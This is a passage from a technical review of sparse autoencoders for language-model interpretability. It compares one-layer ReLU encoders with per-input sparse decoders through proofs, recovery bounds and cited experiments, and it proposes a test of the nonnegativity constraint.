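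| OMP, 4 at a time | 16 | 0.465 | 53,924 |
| OMP, 16 at a time | 4 | 0.489 | 214,774 |
| OMP, all 64 at once | 1 | 0.546 | 689,364 |
| Trained encoder | none | 0.570 | 1,798,710 |

When OMP chooses all 64 features at once, about 82% of its choices match the encoder's, and the two methods differ mainly in the refit. This version accounts for about a fifth of the total improvement. Most of the rest comes from recomputing the residual between choices, which a one-layer encoder cannot do. With the dense decoder, OMP processed 207 tokens per second, while the encoder was nearly 11,000 times faster.

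Mendoza-Smith also proves that OMP recovers every k-sparse code if the directions overlap in few enough coordinates and no direction has too much of its length in a few entries. The trained dictionaries were far from meeting this condition, so the theorem does not explain the results. It covers signed codes and does not use nonnegativity.

The decoder in these experiments applies the sign constraint when it chooses a feature, by taking the largest positive inner product, but not when it refits the weights. Mendoza-Smith reports that choosing by absolute value would select the same features. The supporting evidence is only that the trained encoder's codes contained no negative weights, which does not rule out negative weights after an OMP refit. In the four-direction dictionary, these rules decode the activation (1, 1, −0.1) as (1.1, 1.1, 0, −0.17).

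## What a one-layer ReLU encoder can and cannot decode

The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder applies a single matrix, a bias and a ReLU, which makes it the simplest nonnegative decoder. Unlike a greedy decoder, it never computes a residual.

### ReLU as a threshold

Suppose we have a list of scores u and want the nonnegative code z that minimizes

½‖z − u‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ).

The weights do not interact, so we can choose each one separately. The best value of zⱼ is uⱼ − λ if that is positive and zero otherwise, which is ReLU(uⱼ − λ). This operation is called nonnegative soft thresholding. *Dataless Model Selection with the Deep Frame Potential* (2020) uses this equivalence to treat ordinary ReLU networks as sparse decoders.

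In the decoding problem, ‖Dz − y‖² takes the place of ‖z − u‖², and the weights do interact. A standard iterative method alternates between reducing the reconstruction error and applying the threshold:

z ← ReLU(z + sDᵀ(y − Dz) − sλ),

where s is the step size. Starting from z = 0, the first step gives ReLU(sDᵀy − sλ). This is a one-layer encoder with matrix sDᵀ and bias −sλ. An encoder whose matrix is the transposed dictionary, up to scale, has tied weights. If the directions are perpendicular, one step with s = 1 already gives the exact answer. Otherwise the later steps matter, because they subtract what the current code explains.

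With the earlier four-direction dictionary of three axes and a diagonal, the activation (1, 1, 0), s = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the first step gives about (0.45, 0.45, 0, 0.53). The inactive diagonal gets the largest weight. Repeating the step leads to about (0.87, 0.87, 0, 0.05).

The threshold that the user sets in sparse coding becomes a bias that training can adjust in a network, as *Towards Understanding Residual and Dilated Dense Neural Networks via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2019) points out. Soft thresholding also lowers every weight that survives, while hard thresholding leaves surviving weights unchanged. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) finds that soft thresholding has a worse error guarantee for this reason. The paper suggests that networks may use ReLU anyway because the jump in hard thresholding makes training harder. JumpReLU is hard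 thresholding for nonnegative codes.

### No one-layer encoder recovers every pair

Suppose an encoder ReLU(Wy + c) returns every nonnegative 2-sparse code exactly. Let C = WD, so that Cᵢⱼ is the amount feature j, with weight 1, adds to the score of feature i.

If only feature i is active, with weight t, its score is tCᵢᵢ + cᵢ. ReLU leaves positive scores unchanged, so the score must equal t for every positive t, which means Cᵢᵢ = 1 and cᵢ = 0. If feature j is also active, with weight u, the score of feature i becomes t + uCᵢⱼ. This must still equal t, so Cᵢⱼ = 0.

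C is therefore the identity matrix on m features, which has rank m. But C is the product of W and D, so its rank is at most d. No such encoder exists when m is greater than d.

The proof does not depend on the geometry of the dictionary, so it applies even to the sine-and-cosine dictionary in five dimensions, where every nonnegative 2-sparse code is the only nonnegative code for its activation. The proof also holds when the weights are restricted to a known range. If all active weights lie between 1 and 1.1, for example, the score of feature i must still match its weight throughout that interval, which again forces C to be the identity.

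The proof uses only one property of ReLU, which is that an active feature's weight equals its score. JumpReLU and TopK share this property because they change which features are active but not the values of those that remain. Neither can therefore return every 2-sparse code exactly.

### The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved a theorem of this kind for signed codes in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose the codes have at most K nonzero weights, where K is at least 2, and the dictionary has more features than dimensions and roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. Then an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity must have an amortization gap. The condition on lengths ensures that some other decoder could recover the codes, so the failure is due to the encoder. The proof does not use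 this condition.

The proof uses m codes, each with a different single feature active. Because ReLU cannot output a negative number, the proof requires the encoder to recover only the absolute value of each weight zᵢ. An active feature must have a score of |zᵢ|, and every other feature must have a score of zero or less. The same requirement applies to the sum of two of these codes, which has two active features. Scores add when codes add, so the first feature keeps its score of |z₁| in the sum only if the second code contributes exactly zero to it. Repeating this for every pair shows that the m-by-m matrix of scores is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, so its rank is m. But the scores are computed from only d dimensions, so the rank can be at most d.

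For signed codes, however, the requirement fails for a simpler reason, even with one feature in one dimension, where nothing overlaps. No function of the form ReLU(wz + c) equals |z| for all z, because it cannot fall and then rise again. Nonnegative codes avoid this problem. With d linearly independent directions in d dimensions, the encoder ReLU(D⁻¹y) recovers every nonnegative code. The argument of O'Neill and colleagues works without negative weights, so it also applies to nonnegative codes, where the failure does come from having more features than dimensions.

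O'Neill and colleagues stress that the theorem is about recovering every code exactly in a single pass. It does not rule out an encoder that finds the right features for most inputs, and it does not apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

### One active feature is a different problem

If only one feature is active at a time, the encoder still needs Cᵢᵢ = 1 and zero bias, but the other entries of C only have to be zero or negative, because ReLU removes negative scores. The row of W for feature i must then have inner product 1 with dᵢ and no positive inner product with any other direction. Such a row exists exactly when dᵢ lies outside the cone generated by the other directions. If dᵢ were a nonnegative combination of the others, its score would be a sum of nonpositive terms and could not be 1. Otherwise, a hyperplane through the origin separates dᵢ from the cone, and its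 normal vector, scaled to have inner product 1 with dᵢ, is the required row.

Three dimensions are enough for any number of features. Take the directions (cos θⱼ, sin θⱼ, 1) for angles spaced evenly by Δ around the circle. The row

(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, −cos Δ)/(1 − cos Δ)

has inner product 1 with direction i, 0 with its two neighbours and a negative number with all the rest.

This encoder is sensitive to small errors in the activation. With 1,000 features, each row has a length of about 72,000, so an error of one part in 100,000 can change a score by as much as the feature's weight. The encoder also fails when a second feature is active. If two features on opposite sides of the circle both have weight 1, every score is negative and the code is all zeros.

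The cone condition is also hard to satisfy in a large dictionary. With 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, every dᵢ almost certainly lies in the cone of the other directions, because their nonnegative combinations cover the whole space. A ReLU encoder then fails on some codes with only one active feature. TopK with k = 1 can recover all of these codes because it compares the scores with one another and does not need the inactive features' scores to be negative. With tied weights, unit-length directions and no bias, if feature i is active with value t, its score is t and every other feature j has a score of t⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩, which is smaller unless the two directions coincide.

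### Finding the support when weights are bounded

An encoder that cannot return exact weights may still identify which features are active. Suppose the directions have unit length, the encoder has tied weights, and k features are active with weights between z_min and z_max. Let μ⁺ be the largest positive inner product between two different directions, and μ⁻ the absolute value of the most negative one. Either number is zero if no inner product has that sign.

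An inactive feature receives at most μ⁺z_max from each of the k active features, so its score is at most kμ⁺z_max. An active feature contributes at least z_min to its own score and can lose at most μ⁻z_max to each of the other k − 1. Its score is therefore at least z_min − (k − 1)μ⁻z_max. One threshold separates the active features from the inactive ones if

z_min/z_max > kμ⁺ + (k − 1)μ⁻.

Negative overlaps between features lower their scores, which can switch off an active feature but cannot switch on an inactive one. Positive overlaps raise scores, so they can switch on inactive features as well as increase the scores of active ones.

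For signed codes, the encoder has to compare absolute scores, and any overlap can work in either direction. The condition becomes

|z|_min/|z|_max > (2k − 1)μ,

where μ is the coherence, the larger of μ⁺ and μ⁻. As *Towards an understanding of CNNs* (2018) explains, the classical guarantees for thresholding rest on the same quantities: coherence and the smallest and largest nonzero weights.

The nonnegative condition is never stricter than the signed one, but it is more lenient only if the largest positive and negative overlaps differ in size. For the opposite pair D = [1, −1], μ⁺ is 0 and μ⁻ is 1, so at k = 1 the nonnegative condition holds for any weights, while the signed one always fails. In a random dictionary, the two overlaps are about the same size, so the sign constraint adds almost nothing to this guarantee.

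When all the weights are equal, the signed condition is the same as the coherence bound for OMP, k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. The OMP bound also holds for unequal weights, whereas thresholding depends heavily on the weights. With 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, both bounds allow up to 4 active features of equal weight, but if weights range from 0.1 to 1, the thresholding condition does not allow even one. A single strong feature can then give an inactive feature a score of about 0.12, more than a weak feature receives when it is active alone.

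The four-direction dictionary shows that a better encoder matrix does not always help. The three axes add up to √3 times the diagonal, so in any row of W, their scores add up to √3 times the diagonal's score. If the diagonal feature's row gives the diagonal a score of 1, some pair of axes must have a combined score of at least 1.155. Any threshold that accepts the diagonal alone therefore also accepts that pair, although minimum-sum decoding recovers every pair of features in this dictionary.

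TopK avoids the problem when the weights are equal. With tied weights and a bias of −0.5 on the diagonal alone, the scores are (1, 1, 0, 0.65) when the first two axes are active and (1.58, 0.58, 0.58, 1.08) when the first axis and the diagonal are active. The two largest scores belong to the active features in both cases and, by symmetry, for every other pair. The second code's weights are still wrong, because they are 1.58 and 1.08 when both should be 1.

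Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) allow the rows of the encoder to differ slightly from the feature directions in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*. Each row lies within a distance δ of its direction, and the active weights are random with mean z̄. They set every bias to −2kz̄(δ + μ). If

(1 − δ)z_min ≥ (z_max + 2z̄)k(δ + μ),

every active feature stays on. For any given inactive feature, the probability of switching on is at most

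exp(−2kz̄²/(z_max − z_min)²).

When z̄ is at least half of z_max, as it is for uniformly distributed weights, the bias is at least as large as the maximum interference. Inactive features therefore never switch on, and the result is deterministic. But such a large bias can also switch off active features. With equal weights and δ = 0, the condition becomes 3kμ ≤ 1, which is stricter than the one above. In their simulations, Rangamani and colleagues used a bias only 15% as large so that the encoder would recover more of the support.

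*Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) proves that a ReLU encoder finds the support of nonnegative codes with high probability. For signed codes, it replaces ReLU with hard thresholding.

### The average case for a random dictionary

With random directions, most of the interference cancels, so the encoder usually does much better than these guarantees. Let k features be active with weight 1. Each adds a random amount of typical size 1/√d to the score of an inactive feature, so the total interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d). The largest of about m such values is roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations. A threshold of one half therefore excludes all the inactive features and keeps all the active ones if

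k < d/(8 ln m).

For d = 2,304 and m = 16,384, the formula gives about 30 features. Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008) proved the corresponding theorem in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*. Their decoder keeps the k features with the largest absolute inner products, so it differs from TopK with tied weights only in taking the absolute value. In their simulations with 100 features, the formula matched the point where the success rate fell below about 99.5%.

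A threshold above one half does better because many more inactive features must be excluded than active ones kept. Li and colleagues' formula for separate probes accounts for this and gives about 45 features. As with the linear programs, allowing signed codes acts like doubling the number of inactive features, which lowers the estimate only to about 43.

| Method, for 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions | Active features |
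|---|---|
| Tied encoder, every support, equal weights | 4 |
| Tied encoder, almost all supports, threshold of one half | 30 |
| Tied encoder, almost all supports, best threshold | 45 |
| Signed L1 decoding, almost all supports | 490 |
| Minimum-sum decoding, almost all supports | 638 |

These limits are for getting every feature right, and performance declines gradually beyond them. With the best threshold, a Gaussian approximation gives about 0.4 wrong features per activation, counting both missed and false ones, when 50 features are active, and about 13 when 100 are active. Even when the support is correct, interference changes each weight by about 15% with 50 active features, and removing this error would require a least-squares refit for each activation.

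Unequal weights lower the limit on active features further. In the theorem of Fletcher and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed is proportional to the average squared weight divided by the smallest squared weight. If the weakest active feature has a third of the root-mean-square weight, a limit of 30 active features falls to about 3 for the same number of dimensions. They conclude that L1 methods outperform thresholding mainly in detecting weak features.

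Additional noise lowers the limit only modestly, because interference already acts as noise. If random noise made up 16.6% of the activation's squared length, about the share that the Pythia-160M autoencoder of Nelson and colleagues leaves unexplained, the limit would fall from 30 without noise to about 25.

### What untied weights and training can improve

A trained encoder can use rows other than the feature directions, but for a random dictionary this reduces interference only slightly. If each row is scaled so that Cᵢᵢ = 1, the squares of all the entries of C add up to at least m²/d, because C has rank at most d. The squared interferences in an average row therefore add up to at least m/d − 1. With tied weights, this sum is already about m/d. If features are equally common and occur independently, untied weights can therefore reduce the average squared interference by a fraction of at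 most about d/m. This limit is 14% in the case above, which would raise 45 features to about 52, and 6% at an expansion factor of 16.

Untied weights help much more if the overlaps have a pattern. If every direction contains the same large component, all the overlaps are positive, and encoder rows that leave out this component remove most of the overlap. In the earlier example, where each direction combines a shared unit vector with an individual one, leaving out the shared vector lowers the largest overlap from 0.55 to 0.1.

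Near-duplicate features are harder to separate. Suppose two directions have an inner product of 0.9. An encoder row that responds to the first but not the second must be 2.3 times as long as the first direction, so random interference from other features grows by the same factor. If the row's response to the second direction is 0.5 instead of zero, the factor is only 1.36. The best compromise depends on how often each feature occurs and which other features are active.

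The encoder can also recover more features if some combinations never occur. In the rank proof, Cᵢⱼ must be zero only if features i and j are sometimes active together, and in the support condition, μ⁻ matters only for such pairs. Suppose features come in groups of seven, like the days of the week, with at most one active per group. Each group can place its features on a circle in its own three dimensions. 2,304 dimensions then hold 768 groups, or 5,376 features, and a ReLU encoder recovers every permitted code exactly, even if all 768 groups are active.

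An encoder that relies on such patterns fails when they change. If Monday and Wednesday are both active with equal weights, all seven scores in that group are zero or negative. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained autoencoders on synthetic data that left out some combinations of features. In a small example with three features in two dimensions, the training data contained features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together. The encoder failed on features 1 and 3 together, even though its training had used the true codes. In larger experiments, the autoencoders still did worse than sparse coding when given more training data.

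Training can also give each feature its own threshold. Suppose that a feature has weight 1 when active, which happens with probability π, and that interference is Gaussian with variance σ². The fewest mistakes result from a threshold of

½ + σ² ln((1 − π)/π).

With 50 active features in 2,304 dimensions, σ² is about 0.022. The best threshold is 0.63 for a feature of average frequency in a dictionary of 16,384 features, and 0.52 for a dense feature active on 30% of tokens.

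The best threshold for one feature also depends on which others are active. If features i and j overlap by 0.5, feature j raises the score of feature i by 0.5 whenever it is present with weight 1, so the threshold for feature i should rise by the same amount. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove a related theorem in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, assuming binary codes, independent features and Gaussian noise. If a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to that of some other feature, no function of a single inner product with the activation can give the exact probability that the feature is active given the activation. Evidence about the other feature matters most when its presence is in doubt, so the direction in which the probability rises fastest varies with the activation, whereas a function of a single inner product always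 changes fastest along the same line.

The theorem covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, no matter how well they are trained. It does not cover TopK, where whether a feature is active depends partly on the scores of all the other features.

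## Experiments that replace the encoder with per-input decoding

A one-layer encoder cannot recover every sparse code exactly, but it may still do well on ordinary inputs. To measure how much accuracy it loses, researchers have generated activations from known codes and compared encoders with solvers that optimize a separate code for each activation. They have also tried these solvers on activations from language models, where nobody knows the true codes.

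### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues generated activations from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. They compared four methods:

- an ordinary autoencoder with a one-layer encoder;
- an autoencoder whose encoder has an extra hidden layer, which they call an MLP;
- the ordinary autoencoder's dictionary with an L1-penalized solver in place of the encoder;
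- sparse coding, which uses such a solver while learning its own dictionary.

To score a method, they paired each learned feature with a true one, correlated the two features' weights across inputs, and averaged the absolute correlations. They ran the comparison with three levels of prior knowledge.

| Known in advance | Result |
|---|---|
| True codes, used as training targets | The largest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder |
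| True dictionary | The MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder, and the per-input solver scored highest |
| Neither | Sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the other three methods |

When neither the sparse codes nor the dictionary was known, the ordinary autoencoder also learned a dictionary about 10% less accurate than those learned by the MLP and sparse coding. In a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, the MLP's advantage over the one-layer encoder grew slightly.

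### How negative weights affect the measured gap

O'Neill and colleagues drew the true weights from a standard normal distribution and kept this choice when they revised the paper in January 2025. About half the active weights are therefore negative, and a ReLU encoder cannot output negative values.

Suppose an encoder returned every positive weight exactly and set everything else to zero. If a feature is active with probability p, the correlation between its true weight and the encoder's output would be

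0.5/√(0.5 − p/(2π)).

With 3 of 16 features active, this is about 0.73. No nonnegative code that is zero whenever the feature is absent can do noticeably better. An encoder that returned the absolute value of every weight, as the impossibility theorem of O'Neill and colleagues requires, would score zero because positive and negative weights would cancel in the correlation.

This ceiling affects the comparison with the solver, whose formula has no sign constraint. With the true dictionary, the best score was about 0.75, so even a perfect ReLU encoder would have done no better than the solver. The real encoder also had to reconstruct activations that contained negative weights, which it could do only by giving positive weights to other features. The ceiling does not explain the MLP's advantage over the one-layer encoder, since both end with the same nonlinearity.

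O'Neill and colleagues also varied the numbers of features and dimensions. Sparse coding had its largest advantage in settings where recovery is theoretically possible. The ceiling on nonnegative codes could produce this pattern by itself, because in those settings a signed solver can approach a score of 1 while a nonnegative code stays near 0.7.

Drawing only positive weights would remove the ceiling but not necessarily shrink the gap. The weak thresholds for random dictionaries imply that, at this size, signed L1 decoding can handle about 3.1 active features and minimum-sum decoding about 4.5. These limits are rough for such a small dictionary, but they suggest a solver with the sign constraint would also do better on positive codes.

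### Combinations missing from the training data

Barin-Pacela and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing every active weight uniformly between 0 and 1. They mainly asked whether a decoder still works when familiar features occur in new combinations.

In the training data, whenever feature 1 was active, all the other active features came from the first half of the list. When it was inactive, the active features could come from either half. In the test data, feature 1 was always active and the others came from the second half, so the decoder had seen every feature during training but never these combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how well each method's codes correlated with the true codes. They also trained a classifier on each method's codes to predict whether feature 1 had a weight above 0.5.

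Their solver was FISTA, a faster version of the iterative thresholding method described earlier. With the true dictionary, its correlation rose sharply to nearly 1 once the number of dimensions exceeded about

2k ln(m/k),

or 46 dimensions for 100 features with 10 active. Autoencoders also improved with more dimensions, but they levelled off at correlations between 0.2 and 0.5, even where the solver was almost perfect.

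More data did not help the autoencoders much. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the scores of ReLU and TopK autoencoders stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45 as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU's score fell below 0.1. Dictionary learning with FISTA, which alternates between solving for the codes and updating the dictionary, rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with only 1,000 examples.

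A more powerful encoder did not handle new combinations either. In the earlier three-feature example, adding a hidden layer made recovery almost perfect on familiar combinations. But on the combination missing from training, the encoder still returned only pairs of features that had appeared together in training.

### Changing only the solver

These results could come from a poor encoder, a poor dictionary or both. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the dictionary of each trained autoencoder and replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative solver. They started the solver either from zero or from the encoder's code. The problem is convex, so both starting points led to the same answer after enough steps.

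Changing the solver made little difference for most autoencoders. All three methods had correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for dictionary learning with FISTA. Tuning the L1 penalty helped somewhat. With 5,000 features, for example, it could raise the correlation from 0.25 to 0.4, but FISTA with the true dictionary reached about 0.95.

This happened because the learned directions were inaccurate. With 5,000 features, their average cosine with the matching true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35, and no solver can recover the right code from such a dictionary. Dictionary learning with FISTA also failed at this size. If the number of dimensions followed the formula above, it was about 124, and the best match among 5,000 random directions would also have a cosine of about 0.3. The learned dictionaries may therefore have contained almost no information about the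 true features.

The training set was small for a dictionary of this size. It had 5,000 examples with 10 active features each, so the average feature was active in only 10 examples. The experiment shows that a better solver cannot make up for a bad dictionary, but it provides little evidence about autoencoders trained on billions of tokens.

The result was different for TopK with 100 features, whose directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones. Using this dictionary, FISTA reached a correlation of 0.87, even on the new combinations. In the experiment on training-set size, the TopK encoder with the same number of features had levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45. If the two runs are comparable, better decoding closed most of the gap in this case. According to the text, TopK's advantage disappears at larger sizes, but one figure caption gives its cosine as above 0.9 at every size.

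### Whether the solver imposed nonnegativity

Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe FISTA with the ordinary signed threshold, which allows negative weights even though all the true weights are positive. Their main results therefore do not measure the benefit of requiring nonnegative weights.

With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the nonnegativity constraint was probably unnecessary if the solver had the true dictionary. Only 10 features were active, while the weak thresholds for random dictionaries allow about 17 for signed L1 decoding and 25 for minimum-sum decoding.

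The three-feature example, by contrast, has two dimensions, and any two features can be active together. Its feature directions are unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another. If the first two features each have weight 1 and the third is inactive, the activation equals −1 times the third direction. A signed L1 solver returns the code (0, 0, −1), whose absolute weights sum to 1, instead of the true code (1, 1, 0), whose weights sum to 2. Minimum-sum decoding requires nonnegative weights, so it returns the true code.

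Changing the angles between the features does not fix this. Nonnegative codes for all three pairs can be unique only if the null vector has three positive entries. Signed L1 decoding then recovers a given pair only if the null vector's entry for the third feature is at least as large as the other two combined, which can hold for at most one pair. Yet Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that sparse coding recovered all three features in this example. Their implementation may therefore have excluded negative weights here, though the published formula does not.

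### Results on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B

For language models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used eight text-classification datasets. They trained a classifier on each method's codes and another on the raw activations. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Features | Dictionary learning with FISTA | Sparse autoencoder | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 2,048 | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |
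| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

On Gemma, FISTA beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. The differences on Pythia were tiny, and the models there had trained on only 50,000 tokens.

These tests show that per-input decoding is feasible with 16,384 features. The solver may not have caused the improvement, because each method also learned its own dictionary. The tests also do not evaluate new combinations of features, since the training and test texts came from the same distribution.

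### Is the encoder or the dictionary the bottleneck?

The evidence that the encoder is at fault comes from experiments in which the dictionary is good or stays fixed. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests with the true dictionary, the solver outperformed the encoder, although negative weights inflated the difference. Google DeepMind's gradient pursuit also recovered more of a language model's performance than the trained encoders did.

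*The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues more broadly against shared encoders, linking them to several common problems, including features that never activate, features that activate too often, and single concepts split across several features. Making the codes sparser typically worsened several of these problems. Relying less on a shared encoder, or removing it, significantly reduced them. As a compromise, the paper proposes grouping related features by the angles between them, which takes less computation than a full optimization for every input.

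The main evidence that the dictionary is at fault comes from the solver swaps of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Vafaii and colleagues provide further evidence from Gemma 2 2B, where they compared autoencoders with two methods that have no encoder and infer each input's code iteratively. One is an existing variational method, and the other is their own model, BeFOND, which gives each feature a probability between 0 and 1. The following results are for 524,288 features after training on 50 million tokens. Single-feature accuracy measures how well the best feature identifies a concept. The intervention score measures whether editing features changes one attribute of an entity without changing others.

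| Method | Inference | Single-feature accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | repeated steps | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best autoencoder on each test | one-layer encoder | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Existing variational method | repeated steps | 0.751 | 0.685 |

The existing method did worse than the autoencoders, so repeated inference is not enough by itself. BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns. In ordinary training, a rare feature receives few updates, so its direction improves slowly. BeFOND rescales the updates to compensate. Its advantage was smaller when the classifier could use five features.

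But errors in the inferred codes also lead to errors in the dictionary, because training updates each direction according to which features the method infers are active. When Vafaii and colleagues removed the interactions that let overlapping features compete in BeFOND, it recovered fewer of the true directions in synthetic data, and the drop was larger when the features overlapped more.

The two explanations therefore apply at different stages. Better inference during training can help produce a good dictionary, and a better solver can help once the dictionary is good. Changing the solver after training cannot correct wrong dictionary directions. For language models, we do not know how close the learned directions are to the true ones, so we cannot tell how much a better solver could recover.

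### A better fit may not give more interpretable features

A solver that reconstructs activations more accurately may not produce features that are easier to understand. O'Neill and colleagues tested this on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens and dictionaries of 16,896 features. Their per-input method was a locally competitive algorithm that took 100 steps to find each code.

To measure interpretability, they gave GPT-4o the ten tokens that most strongly activated each feature, along with the output tokens that the feature most promotes or suppresses, and asked it to explain the feature. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The F1 score combines the precision and recall of these predictions.

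| Encoder | Normalized squared error | Average active features | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Per-input solver | 0.070 | 18.6 | about 0.6 |

The per-input solver used fewer features than the one-layer encoder, not counting weights below 0.00001, since none of its weights were exactly zero. But its error was larger, so it is unclear which decoded better. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they had not trained the solver well. The MLP did better on both error and interpretability, which is evidence against the view that only simple encoders find understandable features. However, each method learned its own dictionary, so the result does not isolate the effect of decoding.

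This test may also miss the differences that a better decoder makes. The explanations were based on each feature's strongest activations, but Google DeepMind found that gradient pursuit and the encoder differed mainly on weak ones.

O'Neill and colleagues discuss a further objection, that a powerful decoder might find features the model does not use. A neuron in the next layer takes only one inner product with the activation, so it may be unable to extract a feature that takes 100 steps to decode. They reply that activations result from many layers of computation, so there is little reason to restrict the encoder to one step. This makes complex features plausible, but it does not show that later layers use them. Intervention tests address this more directly, because they check whether changing a feature changes what the model does.

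### A test that would isolate the sign constraint

None of these experiments compares signed and nonnegative decoding on the same trained dictionary. Ramamurthy and colleagues made this comparison for random dictionaries and found that knowing the signs improved recovery. To do the same for a sparse autoencoder, we could freeze its dictionary D, subtract the decoder bias from each activation and run two versions of the iterative thresholding method. The nonnegative version would use ReLU as before, while the signed version would also keep large negative values and move them towards zero by the same amount as positive ones. Both would use the same step size and stopping rule.

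If a signed solution contains no negative weights, it is also a nonnegative solution, because both solvers minimize the same objective. A quick first check is therefore to run the signed solver on real activations and count how often negative weights appear. If they almost never appear, the constraint has almost no effect on that dictionary.

The next step would be to test the solvers on activations with known codes. We could take the encoder's codes for real text, treat them as the truth and multiply them by D to produce activations. These codes would have realistic combinations of features, including ones that often occur together. We could then add errors of realistic size and count how many active features each solver finds and how many inactive ones it adds. Each solver should have its own best L1 penalty λ, since a single value could favour one of them. We could also clip the signed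 solver's negative weights to zero. If this worked as well as nonnegative decoding, the constraint would only be removing unwanted weights, without helping the solver choose the right features.

The experiment has to vary the number of active features. With 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the weak limits are about 84 active features for signed L1 decoding and 104 for minimum-sum decoding. Without noise, both should succeed with 50 active features, but around 95 only minimum-sum decoding should succeed, because of its sign constraint. A trained dictionary may behave differently, so it would help to run the same test on a random dictionary of the same size.

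With noise, the constraint may help a little even when few features are active, because allowing negative weights again acts like doubling the number of inactive features. For 65,536 features, this doubling raises the required threshold by only about 3%, so a much larger benefit would have to come from the structure of the trained dictionary or from errors that do not behave like random noise.

On real activations, reconstruction error cannot determine whether signed or nonnegative codes are better. The signed solver can choose any nonnegative code as well as many others, so its objective is never worse at the same λ. The comparison should use codes with the same average number of active features and test how well they identify concepts and support targeted interventions.

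A final control would reverse a random half of the dictionary's directions. Signed decoding would give the same codes except for flipped signs on the reversed features, but nonnegative decoding could no longer use those features in their original direction. If the results of nonnegative decoding barely changed, the learned signs would contain little useful information.
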